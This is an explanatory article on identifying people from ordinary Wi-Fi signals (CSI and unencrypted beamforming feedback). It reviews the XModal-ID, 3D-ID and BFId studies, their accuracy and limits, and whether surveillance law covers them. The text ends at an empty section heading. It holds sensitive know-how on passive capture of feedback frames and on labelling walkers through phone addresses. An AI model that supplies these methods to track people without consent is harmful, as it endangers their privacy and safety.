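# Identifying people from ordinary Wi-Fi signals, and whether surveillance law covers it

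## How a Wi-Fi signal comes to carry information about a person

Wi-Fi sensing uses ordinary Wi-Fi transmissions to learn about the space they pass through. A Wi-Fi network fills a room with radio waves, and anyone who walks in reflects, blocks and absorbs some of them. Wi-Fi equipment already measures such disturbances because it has to correct for them to recover the data. Software with access to these measurements can estimate whether someone is in the room, what they are doing and, under some conditions, who they are.

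Researchers call Wi-Fi sensing device-free when the people being sensed carry no transmitter. *A survey on CSI-based Wi-Fi sensing datasets and models* (Guarino, Carra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from device-based methods, which follow a phone or a watch and so track its owner only indirectly. Leaving the phone at home prevents phone tracking but not device-free sensing. The first public tool for reading detailed channel measurements from a commercial Wi-Fi card appeared in 2011. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) lists 24 earlier systems that identified people from such measurements, most of them by gait, the way a person walks. Only one of the 24 tried to tell more than 50 people apart. The systems also differ in what they measure and in what counts as identifying someone, and both differences matter when a court or regulator decides whether a surveillance law covers them.

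### Reflections, subcarriers and the channel equation

A radio wave from a router reaches the receiver by many routes. One copy may travel in a straight line while others bounce off walls, furniture and people. Engineers call this multipath propagation. *BeamSense* (Haque, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the human body reflects the waves, diffracts them (bends them around an edge) and scatters them in many directions. Each copy arrives weakened, and delayed in proportion to the length of its route. The copies add up at the receiving antenna, where they strengthen each other if their crests coincide and cancel if a crest meets a trough.

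Two copies of a signal can strengthen or cancel each other, depending on their frequency. Wi-Fi sends data on many frequencies at once, in narrow slices of its channel called subcarriers. Suppose one copy of the signal travels 3.75 metres further than the direct one. On a channel 80 MHz wide, the extra distance contains one more wavelength at the highest frequency than at the lowest. The two copies therefore go through one full cycle of strengthening and cancelling across the channel, which appears as a dip in a plot of signal strength against frequency. Each additional path adds another ripple to the plot, and longer detours produce narrower ripples. A person who enters the room changes this pattern of ripples.

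For each frequency f, the relation between what leaves the transmitter and what arrives is

R(f) = S(f)H(f) + N(f)

where S is the transmitted signal, R the received signal and N noise. Braga, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of Wi-Fi biometrics, use this form. H stands for everything the surroundings did to the signal. It is a complex number, whose magnitude gives the weakening and whose phase gives the shift of the wave within its cycle. The receiver can work out H because every packet opens with training symbols that the Wi-Fi standard fixes in advance. S is therefore known, and dividing R by S leaves H with a little noise. The collected estimates, one for each subcarrier and each pair of antennas, are the channel state information (CSI). With four transmitting antennas, two receiving antennas and 500 subcarriers, a single packet yields 4,000 complex numbers.

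The signal strength that a phone displays as bars is a much less informative measurement. It is one value per packet, combining all the subcarriers, and *BFMSense* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds that it contains no phase. Two people of different build can produce the same total but quite different ripples, and one person can change the total by shifting a few centimetres. Signal strength is enough for simple jobs such as detecting that someone is there, but telling individuals apart requires many numbers that vary with the body.

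CSI also contains distortions from the equipment. The transmitter's and receiver's clocks are not synchronized, so each packet's phase has a random offset. *Detecting Transmit Precoding in Commodity Wi-Fi Channel State Information*, by three Meta engineers (Kamath, Aldana and Guruswamy, November 2026), describes a less familiar distortion. Modern routers aim their transmissions at the receiver, a technique called beamforming. When an aimed packet carries several data streams, the receiver measures the room's effect on the signal multiplied by the effect of the aiming. At two commercial access points (the routers or other stations that run a network), 880 of 896 two-stream packets tested as aimed, though one of the access points marked none of its packets as aimed. In simulations, aiming multiplied the apparent spread of path delays by between 0.3 and 5.7 but barely changed the total power.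 The paper does not cover identification, but its results suggest that a model trained on aimed packets may partly learn how one router aims, and then do worse with another.

### The beamforming exchange

A router with several antennas aims its signal at a device by adjusting the strength and phase at each antenna so that the copies reinforce one another at the device. To do this, the router needs a measurement of the channel, which is how the signal changes between the two. Wi-Fi 5 (the 802.11ac standard) introduced a routine in which connected devices ("clients") measure the channel and report back to the router.

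The router first broadcasts a notice that a measurement will follow. It then sends a sounding packet, which contains training symbols and no data. The router does not aim this packet, so the measurement is free of the mixing that affects ordinary data packets. The client compares the symbols it received with those it expected and calculates the channel matrix H for each subcarrier. If the router has four antennas and the client has two, H is a table of eight complex numbers.

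Sending all of H back would take up too much airtime. Instead, for each subcarrier, the client uses singular value decomposition to factor H into three matrices, H = UΣV†. The columns of V are sets of weights for the router's antennas, ranked by how strongly a signal sent with those weights gets through. Σ holds the strengths, and U describes how the signal arrives at the client's antennas. The router needs only the leading columns of V, one for each data stream it will send. These columns form the feedback matrix, which has four rows and two columns when there are two streams.

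The client then compresses the matrix into angles. A four-by-two complex matrix holds sixteen real numbers, but six of them are redundant. Each column has length one, which removes two, and the columns are perpendicular, which removes two more. The overall phase of a column doesn't affect the aiming, so the client rotates each column's phase until its last entry is a real number, which removes another two. The client expresses the remaining ten numbers as ten angles. *Wi-BFI* (Haque, Meneghello and Restuccia, 2023) tabulates the counts for common antenna arrangements. For this one, six angles describe the first column and four describe the second. In general, M router antennas and N streams give N(2M − N − 1) angles.

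The client rounds each angle to a few bits. It can also report on one subcarrier for a whole group of neighbours, so the count of angles applies to each reported subcarrier. In an example from Haque and colleagues, a channel 160 MHz wide has 500 reported subcarriers, and one report contains 5,000 angles. One of the standard's settings uses six bits for half of the angles and four bits for the other half, which brings the total to about three kilobytes.

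Finally, the client sends the angles to the router in an unencrypted report called beamforming feedback information (BFI). A router serving several clients at once may repeat the exchange about every ten milliseconds, and Haque and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption to the delay that encrypting the report would add.

BFI is a reduced version of CSI. Yi and colleagues showed that, for a client with one antenna, the magnitude reported for each router antenna is the CSI magnitude divided by the combined strength over all the antennas. The reported phase is the difference between the CSI phases of two antennas. BFI therefore preserves the pattern across the antennas but loses any change that affects them all equally. This removes some information about the body, along with the random clock offset, which is the same for all the antennas. Todt and colleagues suggest that the compression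 may help recognition by filtering out noise.

### What a moving body adds

Signal paths that reflect off walls and furniture stay the same length, while paths that reflect off a moving person lengthen and shorten. Each time such a path changes by one wavelength, the received signal rises and falls once. At 5.2 GHz, the wavelength (the speed of light divided by the frequency) is about 5.8 centimetres. If someone walks at 1.3 metres per second directly away from both the transmitter and the receiver, the distance from the body to each grows by 1.3 metres every second, so the whole path grows by 2.6 metres. Dividing that by the wavelength gives about 45 cycles per second (45 Hz). *Attention-based Walking Gait and Direction Recognition in Wi-Fi Networks* (2018) gives the same relation as F = 2V/λ, where V is the walking speed and λ is the wavelength.

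For the torso at that speed, 45 Hz is the maximum. When the same person walks across the line between the two devices, the reflected path shortens on the approach and lengthens afterwards. Its length hardly changes at the moment of crossing, so the fluctuation slows almost to nothing before picking up again. The same walk therefore looks different from different corners of a room, and a slow walk in one direction can resemble a fast walk in another. Most of the gait identification studies in the review by Todt and colleagues had people cross the line at a right angle, which keeps the geometry consistent, and only one compared several viewpoints.

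A walking person's torso moves at a fairly even speed and reflects the signal strongly. Each foot stands still for part of a step and then has to overtake the torso, and a leg that swings forward at 2.6 metres per second can cause fluctuations of up to 90 Hz. A spectrogram, which plots the frequencies present against time, should therefore show a strong band from the torso and fainter traces from the limbs that repeat at every step. These traces are affected by step rate, stride and arm swing, which are all components of gait. *Deep CSI Learning for Gait Biometric Sensing and Recognition* (2019) found that a recorded spectrogram matched a theoretical curve, and took this as a sign that CSI contains a person's gait signature. But the curve modelled only the torso, so the match supports the claim that walking speed shows up in CSI more strongly than the claim that the finer limb pattern does.

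Body size can help identify a person even when they stand still. Height, weight and shape alter how the body scatters, reflects and weakens the signal, as Guarino and colleagues summarise, and so change the phases and strengths of the paths. In *Radio Biometrics*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) used these changes to tell people apart through a wall. One system listed by Todt and colleagues distinguished 32 standing people with 92% accuracy. Posture determines which paths the body meets. It can help separate two people who hold themselves differently, but it can also mislead, since the same person may sit, lean and stand within a minute. All these effects reach the receiver mixed with those of the room. Moving a cupboard also changes H, so a model trained in one room on one day may have learned features of the furniture as well as of the people.

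The measurement rate also limits what a receiver can detect. A receiver needs more than 90 measurements per second to follow a 45 Hz fluctuation. Todt and colleagues recorded CSI about 285 times per second and BFI about 10 times per second. At that rate, BFI cannot capture each cycle of the fluctuation caused by a swinging leg, only a series of snapshots of how the body affects the signal paths. Todt and colleagues still identified walkers from BFI with high accuracy, so rapid oscillation cannot be the only usable trace that a person leaves in the signal.

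### Four tasks and their errors

Reports on Wi-Fi sensing often conflate four tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. The easiest is detecting presence. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lend Me Your Beam*, placed a receiver 20 metres from a home and inferred from BFI whether anyone was inside. They were right in 82.7% of cases when somebody was there and 96.7% when nobody was. Movement detection is also the most widely deployed form of Wi-Fi sensing. *Scaling WiFi Sensing to Millions of Commodity Devices for Ubiquitous Home Monitoring* (2025) describes a system that runs on more than ten million routers. Neither result shows whether a system can tell one occupant from another.

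Activity recognition sorts movements into categories such as walking or sitting down. In the BeamSense experiments, Haque and colleagues recorded three people performing twenty activities in three environments. A good activity recogniser labels a movement the same way whoever performs it, while an identification system has to recognise the same person across many movements. High accuracy at recognising activities is therefore poor evidence that a system can identify people.

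Re-identification links two recordings of the same person. Todt and colleagues compare it to recognising a fellow passenger on the bus every morning without knowing their name. *GaitFi* (2022) treats it as a search in which the system matches a new walk against a gallery of stored ones. An operator can easily add people to the gallery.

To name a person, an operator must link the recording to a civil identity using information from outside the radio measurement. In a scenario described by Todt and colleagues, an observer uses the hardware address of someone's phone to label recordings made on days when the person carries it. A model trained on those recordings then recognises the person on a day when the phone stays at home. If the observer can also link the hardware address to a name, they can name the person as well as re-identify them, without any improvement in the sensing.

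Enrolment means recording a person once, with a label, so that a system can recognise them later. Closed-set identification assumes that each new recording shows an enrolled person, and the system picks which one. With twenty people enrolled, random guessing is right one time in twenty, and a visitor is always misidentified as one of the twenty. Open-set identification does not make this assumption, so the system must also detect when a person is not enrolled. A closed set is plausible for a flat with four residents until a guest arrives, but never for passers-by on a street.

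An open-set system scores how well a recording fits an enrolled person and accepts the match if the score passes a threshold. A false acceptance occurs when the system accepts the wrong person, and a false rejection when it rejects the right one. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. A common summary of both is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

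The size of the database matters as much as these rates. Suppose a system wrongly accepts a stranger in 1% of comparisons. That may be acceptable at a door where the system checks one claimed identity. But if the system compares the stranger with 100 enrolled people and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 63%.

Published studies often omit error rates. Braga and colleagues compared 16 systems and found no reported false acceptance, false rejection or equal error rate for ten of them (62.5%). They also ran an experiment in which 20 people each held a hand five centimetres above an antenna. A neural network reached an average equal error rate of well under 1%, but this required extreme thresholds for 14 of the 20 people. A single threshold for everyone would have worked much worse for some of them than the average suggests.

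### Who can obtain CSI and BFI

Every Wi-Fi device computes CSI, but the numbers normally stay inside the chip. *VesperCSI* (Baydemir, Baghaee and Ulusoy, 2026) compares eleven tools for extracting them. As of October 2026, each tool worked only with particular chips, and most needed a modified driver or modified firmware, the software built into the chip. Todt and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 6% of the Wi-Fi devices in use allow extraction. These limits mostly stop outsiders. A manufacturer or internet provider that controls the software on its routers can give itself access, and movement detection on ten million routers would be hard to explain without such access.

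Collecting BFI requires much less. Almost any Wi-Fi card can go into monitor mode, in which it records all the frames within range, and free programs such as Wireshark can then decode the angles. The observer does not need the network's password. According to figures that Xiao and colleagues cite, over 73% of devices built to the 802.11ac standard or later transmit BFI. Todt and colleagues put the share among all devices in use at over half in 2023.

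The two measurements also differ in where the observer has to be. An observer who records CSI measures the channel between the router and their own receiver, so a person has to disturb that channel to be detected. BFI contains what each client measured at its own position, and one receiver anywhere in range can collect all the clients' reports. A wall between a client and the observer makes little difference as long as the frames arrive, because the report is digital data that the observer's card either decodes correctly or discards.

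The observer depends on other people's equipment. The router has to use beamforming, and at least one client has to be connected and receiving traffic, though it need not belong to the person being observed. Xiao and colleagues also assume that the clients stay still, because a client's movement changes its report. This assumption holds for a television or printer, but usually not for a phone in someone's hand.

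## XModal-ID: matching a walk behind a wall to video footage

In 2016, two systems, WiWho and WifiU, identified people by their gait, using CSI from ordinary Wi-Fi cards. Both needed earlier Wi-Fi recordings of a person's walk to recognise that person. XModal-ID, which researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara presented in 2019, used video instead, so an operator could search for someone who had never walked near the Wi-Fi equipment.

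### The 2016 gait systems

In *WiWho*, Zeng, Pathak and Mohapatra placed a router and a laptop in a room and had volunteers walk in a straight line, one metre to the side of the link between the two devices. The laptop's Intel 5300 card recorded CSI 100 times per second. Software divided the recording into steps and calculated statistics for each step and for the whole walk. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, then picked which member of the group was walking. With 20 volunteers in three rooms, average accuracy was 92% for groups of two, about 80% for groups of six and 75% for groups of seven.

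WifiU's task was much harder. Todt and colleagues list its accuracy as 79.3% among 50 people. It used the same Intel card, and its subjects walked at right angles to the line between the devices. Its classifier was a support vector machine, which learns boundaries between different people's recordings.

WiWho enrolled a person by recording CSI while they walked a fixed path several times. The resulting classifier worked only in that room, because moving the devices changes the signal paths. Zeng and colleagues intended it for homes and small offices, and advised against using it for government identification or at airports. Police could hardly have used it to find a suspect, because the suspect would first have had to walk past their equipment.

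### Simulating the radio signal from video

*XModal-ID* (Korany, Karanam and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement by calculating the signal that a person in a video would produce near a pair of Wi-Fi devices. An algorithm called Human Mesh Recovery converts each video frame into a 3D model of the body's surface with about 2,300 points, and the sequence of models reproduces the person's walk. A second algorithm discards any point that another part of the body hides from the transmitter or the receiver.

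The simulation then adds up the direct signal and the reflections from the remaining points:

s(t) = g(T, R) + Σ AₘGₘ g(T, xₘ) g(xₘ, R)

T and R are the positions of the transmitter and receiver, and xₘ is the position of body point m at time t. The function g describes how a wave of wavelength λ changes as it travels a distance d. It equals exp(j2πd/λ)/(4πd), so the wave weakens with distance and its phase completes one cycle per wavelength. Aₘ is the point's reflectivity, which Korany and colleagues set three times as high for the torso as for the rest of the body. Gₘ accounts for the angle of the surface and is largest when the receiver lies where a mirror at that point would reflect the wave. The formula uses the Born approximation, which includes only single reflections and so leaves out waves that bounce from an arm to the torso and then to the receiver.

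As the simulated legs swing, the distances in the formula change and the signal fluctuates. The simulated person always walks directly away from the midpoint between the two devices, so Korany and colleagues don't need a plan of the real room or the person's route through it. They only need to find a stretch of the real walk that resembles the simulated one.

### Finding a comparable stretch in the real walk

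The Wi-Fi receiver records only the magnitude of the CSI. The relation between speed and fluctuation frequency, F = 2V/λ, holds only if the devices are close together and the person walks straight towards or away from them. On such a path, the frequencies depend almost entirely on how fast the parts of the body move. In other directions, a smaller factor replaces the 2.

Reflections from furniture appear at zero frequency, so the software can ignore them. A wall weakens the reflections from a walker without changing their frequency, so the gait remains measurable as long as the signal stays above the noise. There is therefore a physical reason to expect XModal-ID to work in an unfamiliar room, which was not true of WiWho's classifier.

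The software makes a spectrogram of the walk and searches it for stretches of at least three seconds in which the torso's apparent speed stays nearly constant, because a change in apparent speed usually means that the person has turned. The software keeps only the stretches in which the person walks away from the devices, because these show the gait more clearly. It finds the direction by comparing subcarriers. The ripples in signal strength drift towards lower frequencies across the channel as the reflected path gets longer, and towards higher ones as the path gets shorter.

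The software then calculates twelve features for both the measured and the simulated spectrogram, including the average torso speed, the stride length, the rhythm of the steps and the distribution of speeds in each of four phases of the gait cycle. A small neural network with 30 hidden units uses the twelve differences between the two sets to score how likely the spectrograms are to come from the same person. Because its input is only these differences, the network learns how much weight to give each kind of mismatch and needs no retraining when the operator adds a new person.

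### Eight strangers in five places

Korany and colleagues recruited 18 people, trained the network on ten of them and tested it on the other eight. They placed two laptops 1.5 metres apart, each with two antennas, and recorded CSI 2,000 times per second. The five Wi-Fi test areas were all new to the network, and the researchers filmed the videos elsewhere. In two of the areas, nothing stood between the laptops and the walker. In the other three, the laptops were behind a wall of drywall or plywood. One of those three was a lounge, where people followed two winding routes.

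In the pairwise test, the system had to decide whether a Wi-Fi recording and a set of video clips showed the same person. Its accuracy over 2,256 pairs was 85%, the average of its accuracy on matching pairs and on non-matching pairs. The share of all pairs it got right would be a misleading measure because seven in eight pairs showed different people, so a system that always answered "different" would have been right 87.5% of the time.

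In the ranking test, the system compared each Wi-Fi recording with videos of all eight people. It ranked the right person first in 75% of cases, against 12.5% for random guessing, and in the top three in 97%. The wall made little difference. The right person came first in 78% of cases both with a clear view and through a wall when people walked in a straight line, and in 69% on the winding routes. The difference between the two areas with a clear view was larger, at 87% and 70%. Todt and colleagues list a higher figure for XModal-ID, 80% among six people, perhaps because Korany and colleagues found that accuracy was higher with fewer candidates.

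These results are good evidence that the method works on new people and in new rooms, but the test was small. The 2,256 pairs come from fewer than a hundred Wi-Fi recordings of eight people. The walls were made of materials common in American homes, and the results may not hold for brick or concrete.

The intended police use is also harder than the ranking test. Korany and colleagues describe officers who have footage of a crime and place two Wi-Fi devices outside a building where the suspect may or may not be hiding. Suppose the system is wrong for 15% of matching pairs and 15% of non-matching ones, and checks 100 people, one of whom is the suspect. It would have an 85% chance of flagging the suspect, but would also flag about 15 of the other 99.

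### 3D-ID and the shape of the body

XModal-ID uses how a body moves and largely ignores its build. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Person Re-identification in 3D Space*, tried to recover both from Wi-Fi. Their system, 3D-ID, estimates the direction each reflection comes from. A wave coming from one side reaches some antennas before others, so its phase differs between them. For example, if two antennas are half a wavelength apart and the wave arrives 30 degrees off the perpendicular, it travels a quarter of a wavelength further to reach the second antenna. An L-shaped antenna array can measure both the horizontal and the vertical angle.

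Each of the two receivers had nine antennas, and the transmitter had three. With 30 subcarriers, each receiver took 810 measurements per packet. An algorithm called MUSIC converted the measurements from 100 packets into a coarse image of signal strength by direction, and the software subtracted the reflections that did not change. Smooth surfaces of the body reflect Wi-Fi much as a mirror reflects light, so a single image may miss the legs or the head. 3D-ID therefore combines 15 consecutive images.

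A neural network turns the images into a standard 3D body model with 6,890 surface points and 24 joints. A second network compares two people by the shape of these bodies and the acceleration of their joints. Ren and colleagues tested 3D-ID against a gallery of Wi-Fi recordings, not video. But they trained the first network on bodies produced by a video algorithm, so in principle someone could compare a body reconstructed from Wi-Fi with one reconstructed from footage.

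The 28 participants walked freely in two laboratories, a classroom and a living room. Ren and colleagues trained the system on half of them and tested it on the other half, repeating this with ten different splits. On average, the correct person came first among the 14 candidates in 85.3% of searches (rank-1 accuracy). With all 28 as candidates, the figure was around 80%, but that test must have included people whose data had helped to train the system, since nobody else took part.

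Rank-1 accuracy stayed above 83% in a room Ren and colleagues left out of the training. Accuracy fell to 68.4% when people deliberately changed how they walked. Body shape alone gave about 76%, so the combined system was less accurate with a disguised gait than a system using only body shape.

The three systems for which full set-ups are available made different demands on equipment, but all assumed a single walker:

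| System | Antennas | View of the walker | People walking at once | Enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiWho | Three on the router, three on the laptop | Clear | One | Wi-Fi recordings of several walks in the same room |
| XModal-ID | Two on each laptop | Clear, or through drywall or plywood | One | Video of the person walking |
| 3D-ID | Three on the transmitter, nine on each of two receivers | Clear, or behind a wooden screen | One | Wi-Fi recording, possibly from another room |

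Ren and colleagues joined several Wi-Fi cards to imitate newer equipment, because no ordinary card had nine antennas. With five antennas per receiver, rank-1 accuracy was still about 80%. They tested ranges of up to 4.2 metres.

### Camera footage as enrolment

Xu and colleagues had already told people apart through a wall in 2017, so XModal-ID's contribution was the comparison with video. People could avoid enrolment in WiWho by never walking near the equipment, but XModal-ID lets an operator enrol anyone for whom suitable footage exists, including footage filmed before the Wi-Fi sensor was installed. The person does not have to cooperate or know about it.

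Video can also supply the name that a Wi-Fi recording lacks. A witness or a face recognition system may recognise the person in the footage, and if the Wi-Fi recording matches the video, it can be linked to that person's name. Whether a collection of footage used in this way is a reference database is a legal question under the EU AI Act. Todt and colleagues describe another method, labelling the Wi-Fi recordings using the target's phone.

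In practice, much existing footage may be unsuitable. Korany and colleagues filmed each person from the side, at 60 frames per second, walking along a straight seven-metre path. They averaged the features from four clips, about 19 seconds of walking in total. They also had to calibrate the camera once, using a few points at known positions, to convert the body model into real distances. Police could calibrate a shop's fixed security camera by visiting the shop, but they could hardly do the same for a phone video from an unknown place. The experiment also did not include views from cameras mounted near the ceiling, which would show the body from a different angle.

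Korany and colleagues suggest that the existing networks of public places could report a suspect's presence, but they tested their method only with two laptops of their own. It works best when the transmitter and receiver are close together compared with their distance from the walker, whereas a router and its connected devices may be at opposite ends of a room. The spectrograms cover fluctuations of up to 125 Hz, which requires more than 250 measurements per second. Todt and colleagues recorded only about ten BFI reports per second, which would be far too slow. An operator would therefore need access to CSI and a steady stream of packets.

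Several people walking at once are another obstacle, because their reflections overlap in the spectrogram. *Multiple People Identification Through Walls Using Off-the-Shelf WiFi* (Korany, Cai and Mostofi, 2021) describes a method that separates their signals using differences in time, frequency and position. The work extends XModal-ID but comes from the same laboratory, so it is not an independent check on it.

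### Later tests by other groups

Ren and colleagues ran their own version of WiWho on the 3D-ID recordings and got a rank-1 accuracy of 53.8%, well below the 75% to 92% that Zeng and colleagues had reported. The test was much harder because it had 14 candidates instead of at most seven, and people walked freely and could appear in different rooms. Zeng and colleagues had said that WiWho needed a straight path and separate training for each room, so the lower accuracy confirms those limits and does not contradict the original result.

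The closest independent test of matching Wi-Fi to video is *ViFi-ReID*, by Mao, Tan and colleagues (2024), who trained separate networks to process the video and the CSI instead of simulating a radio signal from a body model. Among 20 people in three indoor settings, the correct match ranked first about 85% of the time, whether the search went from video to Wi-Fi or the reverse. This supports the general claim that the two kinds of recording share enough information to be matched. *GaitFi* offers less support, even though it reached 94.2% accuracy among 12 people, because it combined Wi-Fi and video of the same walk and did not search one with the other.

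ViFi-ReID was an easier test than XModal-ID in one important respect, because Mao and colleagues recorded the video and the Wi-Fi at the same time. When both recordings show the same walk, a network can match them by when a foot lands or the person turns. An investigator whose footage comes from another day could not use those cues. Mao and colleagues also do not state that the people in the test were absent from the training data.

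## BFId: identifying 161 people from unencrypted router feedback

XModal-ID needs CSI and hundreds of measurements per second, so an outsider could rarely run it on someone else's network. BFI is much easier for an outsider to record, and researchers had already used it to detect people, locate them and classify their activities. In 2025, Todt and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany published what they believe is the first attempt to identify people from BFI. Their system, BFId, identified the right person in 99.5% of the walks in its main test. But each person's walks came from a single visit to the laboratory. When the same researchers later tested the method on recordings from another month, it did little better than guessing.

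### Listening from outside the network

The observer in BFId listens from outside the network and sends nothing that the network's owner could notice. Over time, the observer records people crossing the area. To train a model, the observer also needs to know which recordings show the same person. Todt and colleagues assume the observer learns this only occasionally, from another source.

The paper's main example of such a source is the hardware address of the target's phone. When the target walks past with the phone, the observer can attach this address to the BFI reports that other devices, such as a laptop or printer, send at that moment. If the target later leaves the phone at home, as civil rights organisations often advise protesters to do, the trained model supplies the missing address. The observer can do this almost immediately or later from stored recordings.

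The experiment did not include this step, because the researchers already knew who was walking. A real observer would have to work out which phone belonged to whom whenever several people passed together. Many phones also transmit a random address in place of their real one, but it often stays the same on a network the phone has joined before. The method should therefore work better on a café's regular customers than on people walking past outside.

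Many earlier papers describe Wi-Fi identification as protecting privacy, but Todt and colleagues call it an attack because Wi-Fi covers homes and public places, works through walls and can record people without their consent. They imagine an oppressive state that uses a coffee shop's Wi-Fi to record people on their way to a protest. Later, on an ordinary day, its militia waits near the coffee shop and stops anyone the system recognises, without needing to know their names.

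A camera network could do the same, but people can see cameras and choose another route, whereas a router looks harmless. An observer might not need to install anything, since many household Wi-Fi devices are badly secured and can be taken over. In *Is your WiFi spying on you?*, Dumé (2025) reports that Todt concedes security services and criminals have much simpler ways to track people, such as hacking CCTV or video doorbells. The case for concern therefore depends on how widespread and inconspicuous Wi-Fi is, as well as on how accurately it identifies people.

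### Forty walks per person

The 197 volunteers, members of a student panel with an average age of 23, came to the laboratory in November 2024. Each walked back and forth along a fixed path 20 times at a normal pace, which gave 40 walks. They also went back and forth ten times in each of four other styles: fast, with a backpack, carrying a crate of bottles, and through a turnstile.

Four client devices, with two antennas each, reported to the router from different positions. One device's line to the router ran parallel to the walking path. Two were across the path from the router, one at hip height and the other 2.1 metres up, so walkers crossed their lines to the router at a right angle. The fourth was in the neighbouring room, and nobody crossed its line to the router. A separate device that had not joined the network recorded the reports of all four. At the same time, a second router and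 four more receivers measured CSI from the same positions.

Because of technical failures, only 161 people had usable BFI recordings and 170 had usable CSI recordings. Each BFI report contained ten angles for each of 74 frequencies, or 740 numbers. An average walk lasted four seconds and produced 40 reports, at about ten per second.

BFId feeds these reports into a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard recurrent neural network. An LSTM processes a sequence one item at a time, updating an internal state, so it can handle walks of different lengths. Many earlier systems cut every recording to the same length, which discards information about walking speed. Todt and colleagues also gave the network the time since the previous report. They did no preprocessing except putting the numbers on a common scale, because they wanted to show what an observer with no knowledge of radio could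 achieve.

After the last report, further layers of the network convert the state into 161 probabilities, one for each enrolled person. The task is closed-set identification, so the model always picks an enrolled person, the one with the highest probability. The researchers trained the model on a random 80% of the walks and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated this five times with new random splits.

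The information sheet stated that the study would record participants' biometric data, which European data protection law treats as a special category. Of the 197 participants, 181 agreed to let other scientists use their recordings, and KIT offers the data on request for non-commercial research through its *BFId Dataset* page.

### Accuracy within one visit

With normal walks, the model identified people from BFI with 99.5% ± 0.38 accuracy, compared with 0.6% for random guessing. Each test set contained about 1,260 walks, so the model got about six wrong. The margin of 0.38 percentage points reflects only how the result varied between random splits of the same walks, not the uncertainty about other people, rooms or days.

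Todt and colleagues adjusted the traffic to trigger as many reports as possible, so real networks may produce fewer. To test the effect of having fewer reports, they removed some at regular intervals and retrained the model, and accuracy fell only slightly. Accuracy also stayed above 90% when they trained the model on only 20% of the walks, which is about eight walks, or half a minute of walking, per person. An observer who used a target's phone to label the data might therefore need only a handful of passes, provided that later passes resembled them as closely as they did in this experiment.

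Todt and colleagues also trained the model on normal walks only and tested it on the other four walking styles. The BFI model still identified people reliably in all four, though less well when they walked fast or went through the turnstile. The equivalent CSI model was 50% to 60% accurate for people with a backpack or crate and only around 10% accurate for the other two styles.

### Why BFI did better than CSI

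On normal walks, the CSI model's accuracy was 82.4% ± 0.62, well below the BFI model's. Todt and colleagues had expected the opposite, because BFI is a compressed version of CSI and they recorded it far less often. They suggest that the compression may filter out noise, and that beamforming packets measure the space around the antennas in more detail, since each BFI report had 740 numbers and each CSI measurement only 212.

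The comparison was slightly uneven. About 16% of the CSI measurements covered 2,025 subcarriers, but Todt and colleagues used only the more common measurements, which covered 53. The LSTM was also a poor fit for the long CSI recordings. An average walk produced 1,241 measurements, and removing half slightly improved accuracy, perhaps because an LSTM gradually loses information about the start of a long sequence. When the researchers trained the CSI model on only 20% of the walks, accuracy fell as low as 28%.

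Todt and colleagues also rebuilt LW-WiID, a 2021 system designed for CSI that processes the data before classifying it, and ran it on their own recordings. It did much better on CSI than the LSTM and roughly matched BFId's results on BFI. The gap between 99.5% and 82.4% therefore probably comes more from the model than from the amount of information in the two measurements. BFI's advantage is that a standard neural network can use it without special preparation, which makes it more accessible to an observer without expertise.

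Some older systems performed poorly with larger groups when tested on the same recordings. FreeSense, a 2016 system, had a published accuracy of 88.9% among six people. On the Karlsruhe data, its accuracy was about 69% among six people chosen at random and fell much further as the group grew.

### Four positions, four separate models

Dumé reported that BFId worked "regardless of the recording angle", but this is true only if the model has been trained for that angle. Each of the four positions gave high accuracy when training and test recordings both came from that position. The client in the neighbouring room did only slightly worse than the others. The client whose line to the router ran parallel to the walking path had the best average, although Todt and colleagues had expected it to capture less of the body. They suggest that a walker affects this link weakly but for the whole length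 of the path.

When they trained a model at this position and tested it at each of the other three, accuracy was below 5%. The two clients across the path differed mainly in height, so the researchers also tried transferring a model between them. CSI accuracy again stayed below 5%, while BFI accuracy was somewhat higher and exceeded 25% when they trained on the lower client and tested on the higher one.

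The clients had recorded the same walks at the same time, so differences in clothing, mood or pace cannot explain the failure. The model had learned how each person disturbs one particular radio link, which was of little use on another. An observer can partly get around this, because a single labelled walk can enrol a person on the links of all the clients in range. But if a café moved its printer, the observer would probably have to start again for that link. Recordings made in one café would be unlikely to help in another, though in the protest example the state uses the same coffee shop both times.

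### What the model may have learned

Todt and colleagues set up the experiment to capture gait. They placed most antennas at about hip height and asked participants not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels. But they acknowledge they do not know how gait affects the beamforming reports, and several of their results suggest that fine leg movements matter little.

Ten evenly spaced reports per second cannot follow anything above 5 Hz. They can capture the rhythm of a person's steps, at roughly two per second, but not the rapid fluctuations from a swinging leg. Removing reports made little difference, which suggests that the model did not depend on quick movements. Walking speed cannot be the whole explanation either, because the model still recognised people who were hurrying. It may instead have relied on things that hardly change during a visit, such as height, build, and the clothes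 and shoes someone wore that day.

Each participant did all their walking in a single appointment of up to an hour. If an antenna or a chair had moved slightly between two appointments, the model could have told the two participants apart by the change in the room. *BFId*'s random split would not have revealed this, because each person's training and test walks came from the same appointment. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) examines a similar problem in systems that identify drones by their radio signals. Researchers often cut a recording into segments and split them at random, so segments with the same background and device end up in both the training and test data. A drone detector with an advertised accuracy of 99% may then perform near chance in a new environment. Todt and colleagues kept each walk whole when splitting their data, which is a stricter test than dividing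 up a single walk, but it still can't show whether the model recognized the person or the conditions during their appointment.

The researchers checked whether the model was recognising the room. They had made 45-second recordings of the empty room before recording participants, and they ran the trained model on these. If the model had learned the state of the room, it should have picked the person who walked just before or just after each empty recording. Most of these recordings had a participant on either side, so the researchers considered the model's two most likely answers. Its top-2 accuracy was only 2.34%, compared with about 1.2% for two random guesses among 161 people.

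This is evidence against the model having used the state of the room to identify people, but it cannot rule out clothes or shoes, since these were not in the empty room. The evidence is also rather indirect, because the model had processed only recordings of people walking. Its answers for an empty room might be close to arbitrary even if it did use the state of the room when somebody was there.

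### The same people in another month

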